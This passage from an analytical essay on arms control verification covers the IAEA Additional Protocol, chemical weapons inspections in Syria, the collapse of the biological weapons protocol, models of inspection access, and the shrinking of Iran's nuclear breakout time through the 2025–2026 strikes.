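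In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Some measures required no new agreement. For example, inspectors could take environmental samples in places they already had the right to enter, and look for traces of undeclared work. Other measures needed new consent from each state, and in 1997 the Board of Governors approved a model text for these agreements, the Model Additional Protocol.

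A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and ore-processing plants. Inspectors get multiple-entry visas and "complementary access" to places beyond the declared facilities. They can compare a state's reports with one another and with other information. If a mine produces more uranium than the declared plants receive, for example, they have a reason to ask where the rest went. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the reforms after 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards and credit them with making the system much more effective.

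If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. It may then reduce inspections at some of the state's facilities and accept longer detection times, because it no longer has to assume that a secret plant could convert diverted material. This saves money and makes safeguards less intrusive, but it also makes a mistake more serious, since a state that has hidden such a plant will face fewer inspections at its declared facilities. The warning time expected from denatured fuel in 1946 had also depended on the absence of secret separation plants.

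A broader conclusion still rests on the absence of evidence. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a paper from the American research centre NPEC, notes that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure that inspectors would discover every undeclared activity at an undeclared location. The protocol gives inspectors more places to visit and more records to compare, but they still need some clue to find an undeclared site.

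The protocol is also voluntary. According to an undated IAEA statement, 136 states had protocols in force, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The statement also said that funding had not kept pace with demand. A government planning a secret programme has a reason not to join. Its refusal may arouse suspicion, but states refuse for other reasons too, so refusal is a much weaker sign of danger than an illegal mine would have been.

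The protocol also does not lengthen any of the conversion times. A state that has accepted it may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, and each step closer to weapon material reduces the warning that inspectors can give. This problem later dominated the dispute over Iran.

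## 1993–2026: Why dual-use technologies are harder to verify

Nuclear inspectors can measure how much bomb material a plant holds, an advantage other inspectors lack. Chemical plants make and use many toxic substances for lawful reasons. A biological laboratory can grow as much of a dangerous microbe as it wants from a tiny sample.

States have banned biological and chemical weapons anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, has an international inspectorate and lets any member demand an inspection of another.

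### Declarations and routine inspections

Members of the chemical convention must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, destroy both, and declare civilian sites that handle certain chemicals. According to Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) establish the facts, and its Executive Council of 41 governments judges what those facts mean.

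The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. The ban therefore covers poisons nobody has invented yet, which is the flexibility the Acheson–Lilienthal report called for. But defining weapons by purpose also brings back the question of intention, which the 1946 plan was designed to avoid. Checking quantities helps inspectors somewhat, because a firm that uses ten tonnes of a chemical a year and stores a thousand will have to explain why.

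Routine inspections cover less than the ban because they are based on lists of particular chemicals. Chlorine, a common industrial chemical, is not on the lists, yet attackers in Syria used it as a weapon. Trapp compares chemical inspection to risk assessment and spot checks rather than to nuclear accountancy. The main exception is the destruction of declared weapons, which inspectors monitor systematically.

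According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014. Inspectors had visited about 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, so roughly three in five had never been inspected after 17 years. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* reports that the main database of chemicals grows by 15,000 substances a day. Most have nothing to do with weapons, but no inspection list could be updated that quickly.

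Many members broke the rules without hiding anything. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing, often because governments lacked the necessary laws or expertise. The OPCW treated these cases as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help. When the United States and Russia could not destroy their stockpiles by the final deadline of 2012, it asked for regular reports and visits instead of imposing sanctions. This patience was reasonable because inspectors knew where the weapons were, but it prepared the OPCW poorly for dealing with hidden ones. For about 15 years, the Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus, and it delayed or avoided a decision when members disagreed.

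### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's main tool against hidden weapons is the challenge inspection. Under Article IX, members should try consultation first whenever possible, but this does not limit their right to request an inspection.

The voting rules make a request for an inspection hard to block. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it. A decision on what to do about the findings is much easier to block. It needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, so 14 members can prevent it by withholding their support.

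No member has ever requested an inspection of another member. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Trapp writes that governments were reluctant to use an untried procedure in Syria and apparently thought the political risks were too great. A badly run inspection could also have discredited the procedure.

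In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give another reason: states do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. That power would struggle to find the 31 votes needed to block an inspection, so it can help mostly afterwards, by disputing the findings and, if it is a permanent member of the Security Council, vetoing penalties there.

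### Syria, 2013–2026

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention in September under a deal between the United States and Russia. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Within about a year, the OPCW and the United Nations had eliminated the declared stockpile and disabled the declared production plants.

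By 2014, new chemical attacks had been reported and doubts were growing about whether Syria had declared everything. The Council had already told inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to the Syrian programme, and had kept no power to stop a visit. Members did not use this right to name sites either. Instead, the OPCW's director-general set up one team to investigate alleged attacks and another to examine the declaration, both with Syria's consent. This avoided a confrontation, but the members had never agreed on the teams' terms of reference. According to Trapp, the teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which made it easier to accuse them of bias.

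In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to determine who was responsible for the attacks. After it blamed Syrian forces for some of them, Russia vetoed its renewal. OPCW members then voted in 2018 to give the job to the OPCW itself. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the first result, in 2020, when investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in late March 2017. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first such sanction in the OPCW's history, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Establishing responsibility had taken three years, and imposing a penalty took another. Syria could easily bear that penalty, so R stayed close to C in the earlier algebra.

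In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites after an attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions one of its targets. An inspection would have tested the coalition's evidence about that site, but would not by itself have stopped another attack.

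In December 2024 the head of the OPCW (2024) reported that 19 issues with Syria's declaration remained open after 11 years of work. That month rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, and the new government began to cooperate. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* mentioned evidence of nerve agent at an undeclared site. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production plant, two storage sites and hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July.

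The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The search continues because the OPCW has had reason to suspect about 100 sites beyond the original 26. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that in early November a team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

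The inspectors' doubts of 2014 were justified, but finding these weapons took about 12 years and a new government. Verification worked far better on the stockpile Syria declared than on the weapons it hid.

### Why the biological protocol failed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had good reason to want inspectors, because the Soviet Union had run a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's complete draft, and the talks collapsed.

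American officials gave three main reasons. They said the protocol would not help them tell whether a country was keeping the convention, because equipment for vaccines and other lawful products can also serve a weapons programme. They also thought visits would endanger the secrets of American companies and of military research on defences against biological attack. Finally, they were concerned that the protocol would weaken export controls on dangerous materials and equipment.

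Supporters of the protocol thought declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to run and give governments a way to clear up suspicions, though they did not claim it would catch every violator. Their argument resembles the IAEA's defence of safeguards. It is somewhat persuasive, because a violator would have had to keep a false declaration consistent for years.

Experience in Iraq supports the American doubts about detection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, write that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, and outsiders discovered it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than the protocol would have granted. More access might have helped in other countries, but it would also have increased American worries about secrets.

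### Two bounds on access

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a proposed inspection regime can be too weak and too intrusive at once. One state monitors another that might secretly arm. More access makes monitoring more likely to expose a secret effort in a given period, but it also gives the monitoring state information it could use in a war or an arms race, such as where the other side's forces are weak.

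The first condition is that cheating must not pay. Let s be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within the period, k its cost, and G what success is worth compared with being caught. S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the condition is

[s + p × (1 − s)] × S ≥ s × G − k.

The cheater loses the reward if monitoring exposes the effort before it succeeds, or if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known. The smallest p that satisfies the condition is the lower bound on access, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

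The second condition protects the inspected state. Let W(p) be what the monitoring state could expect from attacking or out-arming the other with the information it has gained, and M the most that the inspected state can concede before it would rather shut the inspectors out and arm openly. The deal is safe only if

W(p) ≤ M.

The largest p that satisfies this is the upper bound, or security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the lower bound is no higher than the upper one.

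The numbers here are invented, and only p varies within each case. If s is 10%, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 50, cheating stops being worthwhile once p reaches 33%. M is 56, and an attack without inside information is worth 40. If full access would add 20 to the value of an attack, the inspected state can accept any p up to 80%. If full access would add 80, because weapons sites also hold many other secrets, the state can accept a p of only up to 20%.

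| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Value full access adds to an attack | Lowest p that deters | Highest p that is safe | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 33% | 80% | 33–80% |
| 50 | 80 | 33% | 20% | None |
| 30 | 80 | 11% | 20% | 11–20% |

In the middle row, any inspection that would deter the cheater also exposes too much. A compromise p of 27% would be too low to deter the cheater and would still expose too much, so negotiators would have to change what the agreement covers or how inspectors work. They could ban something that gives a violator less to gain, as in the bottom row. They could also use satellites and spies, and if these already reach the lower bound, nobody has to admit inspectors.

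Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, since civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspectors, partly because they would have seen how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

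Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most tragic example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to the Office because it had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full access and the war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible and supported by Saddam's recorded conversations. The second assumes that the American government would have accepted a finding that Iraq had no active weapons programmes.

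In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if access revealed nothing except cheating, even where a violator could arm quickly and the other state would respond slowly. The other state would respond just as slowly without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing. A deal that gives too little protection to meet the timing condition can therefore still be better than no deal. This holds only if the deal leaves the other state's ability to respond unchanged. A state that destroys its own weapons or closes its laboratories under the agreement will respond more slowly afterwards, as Bush and Groves feared in 1946.

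The model also assumes that enough access would expose almost any cheating. Coe and Vaynman point to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion and established that the programmes had ended. But the country was under occupation, and even that much access might not be enough to find a small biological laboratory.

A neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies. A government might reasonably doubt that it would keep out spies, since the CIA used inspections in Iraq to spy.

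### How technology moves the bounds

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why these bounds differ between technologies. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert the civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If military use is hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access, which raises the lower bound. If the technology is highly integrated, each visit exposes more unrelated secrets, which lowers the upper bound.

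They apply the two variables to 24 military technologies. The table shows five of them.

| Technology | Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Low | Limits checked by satellite, with inspections added later |
| Nuclear materials | No | Low | Permitted under inspection |
| Chemicals | No | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Weapons banned, with inspections designed to protect trade secrets |
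| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | High | Weapons banned, without inspections |
| Warships | Yes | High | Limits on size and number, without inspections |

Verification is difficult when a technology combines low distinguishability with high integration, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". They place biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology there, and expect artificial intelligence to join them. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it, and inspecting spacecraft would have exposed military and commercial secrets.

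A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and the same kinds of launch pad for satellites and warheads. By the early 1970s its military missiles were in silos, and its space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the SALT agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman had credited better reconnaissance satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because those satellites made the silos visible.

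Negotiators can also choose to limit an activity that is easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires large plants, and there are few of them. Weapons work is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, and a state may do it at any of its many military bases. Verifying a production ban therefore requires less access and exposes fewer secrets.

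Vaynman and Volpe's explanation of the chemical and biological weapons conventions depends heavily on how they classify the two technologies. They describe both chemical and biological agents as weapons that only specialised military units use, and both industries as part of many sectors of the economy. Yet they place chemical technology among the niche technologies and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Biology's wider use in medicine and defence could justify this, as could the fact that a small culture is harder to find than a stockpile of sarin. But if both technologies were classified the same way, the variables would no longer explain why only the chemical convention has inspectors.

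### Scoring 31 agreements

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre tried to measure whether states verify dangerous weapons more strictly. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues), came out of a two-day event in April 2026. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

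| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| JCPOA (the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (surveillance flights over members' territory) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

High-risk agreements scored an average of 13.97 points more than low-risk ones. This fits the idea that states demand more checks on more dangerous weapons, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, but scores about half as much as Open Skies.

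The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the scores partly reflect their opinion of what makes verification good. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, automatic inspections and coverage each have 1.5, and the other two variables count for less. Readers can change the weights in an online tool and see how the rankings change. Counting mechanisms favours a treaty with many weak checks over one with a single strong check, and a right that nobody uses, such as the right to request a challenge inspection, can still add points.

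With only 31 agreements, a few can account for much of the gap. If 15 high-risk agreements had an average score of 35, removing START I, New START and the INF Treaty would lower that average to about 30 and shrink the gap by more than a third.

Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the highest scores better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could both demand strict checks because they had the same reasons and the same power to insist. This explanation fits the top three treaties but fits the fourth, the JCPOA, poorly, because Iran accepted inspections of its programme and the other parties did not open theirs in return. A state under enough pressure may accept intrusive checks without symmetry.

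Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study who does the inspecting, and counted 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. International bodies are used for 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9% in bilateral ones. These bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means are in bilateral treaties. Because the percentages describe only what negotiators chose, they do not show which inspectors caught more violations.

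Neither study can easily separate the effects of politics from those of technology. The strictest bilateral treaties cover missiles, which are comparatively easy to distinguish from civilian goods, while the chemical and biological conventions have many members and also cover technologies that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A strict bilateral treaty on biotechnology would help to show which matters more, but there isn't one. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in a 2026 book. She argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for instance after a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. In her account, states that expect deception then take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive verification, while those that already had informal understandings settle for light monitoring.

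## 2003–2026: Iran, breakout time and the use of force

Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), around an estimate of Iran's breakout time. The dispute had begun more than a decade earlier, when outsiders learned the extent of Iran's nuclear work. Beasley and Mehvar (2024) write in *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* that Iran halted the possible military parts of its programme in 2003 but kept developing uranium enrichment, which it called peaceful. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, Iran could run 164 enrichment centrifuges, and about ten years later it had 19,000.

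During that decade the United States opposed any enrichment in Iran, and Iran insisted that it would never permanently give up enrichment. The Obama administration dropped the demand for zero enrichment. Together with Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, it sought limits that would keep Iran a known number of months away from a bomb.

### What the number measured

In these talks, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one nuclear weapon. This is narrower than breakout time in the timing condition, because it leaves out the time needed to build the weapon.

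The estimate depends on how much enriched uranium the country already has, how highly enriched it is, and how many centrifuges of each type the country can use. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), a former American nuclear security official compares these variables to sliders. Raising all of them shortens breakout time, but a negotiator can hold it steady by allowing more uranium and fewer centrifuges. The enrichment level matters a great deal because most of the work comes early. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach the 90% level typical of weapons.

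Experts with the same data could reach different estimates of breakout time, because they had to guess how many centrifuges would break down and how quickly Iran could rearrange the rest. The United States kept its calculations secret, and Iran made its own. Beasley and Mehvar report that Iran at first resisted using breakout time, but by the end of 2014 accepted that the United States would not agree to less than a year. From February 2015 Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, worked out limits that would give a breakout time of one year.

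Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they cannot measure breakout time directly. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, an outline published in April 2015, three months before the final deal, shows how the negotiators converted a breakout time in months into quantities inspectors could check.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of the limit |
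|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20%, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Estimated breakout time | 2–3 months | At least 1 year | 10 years |

Iran also agreed to redesign an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons, and to send its used fuel abroad.

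### Why a year seemed long enough

The Washington Institute, an American research centre, says the United States considered one year enough to organise a diplomatic or military response. Inspectors were in Iran's enrichment plants every day, so they would have noticed an open breakout almost at once, leaving other governments most of the year to act.

The deal also set part of the response in advance. If Iran broke its commitments, other governments could "snap back" the sanctions they had lifted. Under the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal, a complaint would lead to a new vote on keeping United Nations sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them. Baruch had tried instead to abolish the veto for atomic violations.

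In *The Iran Time Bomb*, Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh still doubted that a year was enough. Michael Hayden had directed the CIA, and Olli Heinonen had run safeguards at the IAEA. They expected American intelligence agencies to take months to become confident enough to present a case to the president. Iran would then question the evidence and draw out negotiations, and the United States would have to persuade the other parties, including Russia and China. They also thought Iran would cheat in small steps, each too minor to provoke a crisis.

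In a hypothetical case where detection takes one month, confirmation three, persuading other governments four and preparing to act two, the response begins after ten months. Two more months of argument would use up a one-year breakout time. Disputes over compliance can last much longer than that, as the six-year dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile did.

According to Iran International's *US Officials*, Robert Einhorn, a former American arms control official, later considered even six months long enough to respond to an overt breakout, by force if necessary. He and Hayden's group were considering different violations. A year was probably enough to respond to a government that expelled inspectors and reconfigured its centrifuges, at least for a country willing to act without the Security Council, because the violation would be hard to dispute. If a government slightly exceeded several limits,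 its defenders would have plenty of arguments, and it would be unclear when the year began.

### A secret plant

A breakout time calculated from declared plants does not cover secret ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, American intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities.

The negotiators responded by extending monitoring to earlier stages of the supply chain. Under the White House outline, inspectors would have access to uranium mines and continuous surveillance of ore-processing mills for 25 years, and surveillance of the production of important centrifuge parts for 20 years. Iran also had to buy sensitive equipment through an approved channel. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed its own hidden sources of uranium and centrifuges. Iran could keep its national mines,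 which the 1946 plan would not have allowed, but inspectors could track the uranium they produced.

Inspectors could also ask to visit suspicious sites, although Iran could delay them for up to 24 days. Critics wanted access "anytime, anywhere". The Carnegie Endowment replied that the delay would make no significant difference, because inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material on surfaces years later. This is a good answer for a hidden enrichment plant, but it is less convincing for research on the other parts of a weapon, which need not involve nuclear material.

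### Stored centrifuges and expiry dates

Even at the declared plants, the one-year breakout estimate depended on assumptions about what Iran would do. FPRI (2015), from an American foreign policy institute, objected that the calculation assumed Iran would start up no more centrifuges for a whole year after expelling the inspectors. It considered dismantling most of the surplus centrifuges a better guarantee. The deal put them into storage under IAEA monitoring, so taking them out would have given a warning, but using them would have shortened the breakout time.

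Opponents objected more loudly to the JCPOA's expiry dates. *One Year to Implementation of the JCPOA* (2017), from the Israeli research institute INSS, warned that Iran was developing better centrifuges and could install them once the limits lapsed, leaving other countries with few options. Donald Trump said during his 2016 campaign that Iran could keep the terms and still get a bomb "by simply running out the clock". Spoehr argued in *"Final and Fully Verifiable" Denuclearization* (2019) that an agreement whose restrictions end cannot count as final.

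Supporters replied that Iran would still have to follow the Additional Protocol and the NPT after the other limits ended. The Arms Control Association added that American intelligence thought Iran weighed benefits and drawbacks, which gave other governments a chance to influence its decision. Neither reply changed the fact that governments would have had much less time to respond to a breakout in year 16, even though permanent inspections would have detected it. The deal gave governments time, and its value after ten years depended on how they used it. It was still an improvement on 2013, when they had only two or three months to respond.

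### The time to build a weapon

The one-year figure also left out the work of turning uranium into a bomb. The Arms Control Association reports that former American officials estimated this would take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build a bomb if it decided to do so. Iran was also unlikely to break out for one untested weapon, and making enough material for several would have taken longer.

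On these estimates, the total time needed to build a weapon was much longer than the commonly quoted breakout time. The Arms Control Association warns that confusing the two can make a military strike look more urgent than it is, but it also acknowledges that a country could hide the work after enrichment more easily. Enrichment at a declared plant happens at a known location. Once the uranium has gone to a hidden workshop, other states may know about the violation and still have no target. A government relying on force is therefore safer treating the shorter figure as its deadline. The longer figure matters more for sanctions and negotiations, which can still work after the material has disappeared.

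War on the Rocks had argued during the negotiations that whether others could stop Iran would depend on monitoring and the American military's ability to react, as well as on the number of centrifuges.

### From twelve months to twelve days

In October 2017 President Trump refused to certify that Iran was complying, although the IAEA and American intelligence agencies judged that it was. In May 2018 he withdrew the United States from the deal, so good verification had not been enough to keep a leading party in an agreement it disliked.

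A year later Iran began to exceed the limits one after another, telling the IAEA about each step in advance. The Arms Control Association saw this as pressure for sanctions relief, since there was no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Estimated breakout time had nevertheless fallen to between three and six months by June 2020. In April 2021, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, Iran began enriching to 60%. Hansler reported for CNN that in 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days.

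| Period | Estimated time to material for one weapon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2–3 months | The White House |
| Under the deal, to early 2019 | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2021 | A few months | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2023 | About 12 days | Hansler |

The gap between inspections mattered more as breakout time shrank. Crisis Group quotes an unnamed American diplomat who warned that breakout time would soon approach the "margin of error", because inspectors visited only about once a week and Iran did not reliably keep the cameras on. If Iran had started the day after a visit, a week could have passed before the next one, leaving five of Kahl's 12 days. The 24-day limit on access had been about 7% of the breakout time when breakout took a year, and was now twice the breakout time.

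Returning to the old limits would not have restored the old breakout time. Iran could send uranium abroad and remove centrifuges, but its engineers would keep what they had learned about running more advanced ones. In 2022 American officials expected a revived deal to give a breakout time of less than 12 months. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022), from JINSA, a Washington institute critical of the deal, estimated 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran kept its advanced centrifuges in storage. Under the original timetable, Iran could have begun to shorten its breakout time further by early 2026.

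### Sabotage and the strikes of June 2025

The American diplomat quoted by Crisis Group also said that the United States could "put more time on the clock" by military or other means. How much time such means add depends on the target, as an explosion in July 2020 at a centrifuge assembly plant in Natanz had already shown. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) estimated that the explosion probably delayed a large expansion of enrichment by at least a year. But the explosion did not lengthen the breakout time, then about four months, because Iran still had its uranium and installed centrifuges. Reducing what a country may be able to do later is useful only if its government intends to wait.

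On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, and the United States joined it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began. The agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report of November 2026 quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

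The fate of the uranium was just as unclear, because Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to it. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that, before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities.

American estimates of the delay soon diverged. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was up to two years. Any such estimate depends on whether the uranium survived and whether Iran has working centrifuges elsewhere, and inspectors could no longer check either.

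### What happened to monitoring

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA says it has therefore lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning it can no longer connect what it last measured with what exists now. By November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for about 17 months, far beyond its one-month goal.

Iran cited the attacks as a reason for keeping inspectors out. According to PBS, it told the IAEA in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. A government in Iran's position may also regard its declarations as a list of targets. Soviet officials had similar reasons to fear the survey of their uranium that the Baruch Plan proposed.

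The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this war also damaged nuclear facilities. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the IAEA's June reports differed very little from those it had issued just before the war. The second round of bombing left the agency knowing no more about the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) describes a near-total loss of monitoring at Iranian nuclear sites.

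In September 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the undamaged power plant at Bushehr that month but no other site. In November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), which does not mean the agency had found a diversion. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from returning.

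### Did force buy time?

Force met one criterion that diplomacy might not have met: the attackers disabled the known plants in less than two weeks, without needing a Security Council vote. The attacks probably closed Iran's shortest route to bomb material for some time, but the evidence that Iran had no other route became much weaker.

Strikes can make the timing condition easier or harder to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strikes lengthen breakout time to 18 months and that other states need 2 months to respond, which leaves 16 for detection. If monitoring has a 15% chance of exposing a renewed effort each month, the chance of catching it in time is about 93%. If the inspectors' departure cuts the monthly chance to 5%, the chance of catching it in time falls to about 56%. Getting back to 93% would require about 51 months for detection, so the strikes would have to delay Iran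 by more than four years to make up for the lost monitoring.

Spies and satellites may do better than 5%. The attackers plainly had good intelligence about the known plants. They may also be willing to strike again, which could discourage Iran from rebuilding or encourage it to build somewhere harder to find. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that an attack would only set the programme back and might lead Iran to seek weapons as a deterrent. By the end of 2026, no public evidence showed which effect was stronger.

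Two earlier Israeli attacks had simpler targets. The 1981 raid on Iraq destroyed a reactor that had not yet started operating, closing one route to plutonium. Despite its secret enrichment programme, Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Those ten years are a poor measure of how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because nobody knows how quickly Iraq would have built one with a working reactor under inspection. Some historians think the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

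In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria cleared the site, admitted inspectors once in 2008, and then kept them away for years. Syria is not known to have built another reactor, which makes this the most successful of the three cases in terms of delay. But civil war broke out in 2011, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the raid.

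| Attack | What it stopped | What is known about the delay | Later monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | No bomb by 1991, but a secret enrichment programme | Inspections continued at declared facilities and missed the secret work |
| Syria, 2007 | One probable reactor | No known replacement | One visit in 2008, then years without access |
| Iran, 2025 | Three enrichment plants | American estimates from months to two years | No access to the bombed sites by November 2026 |

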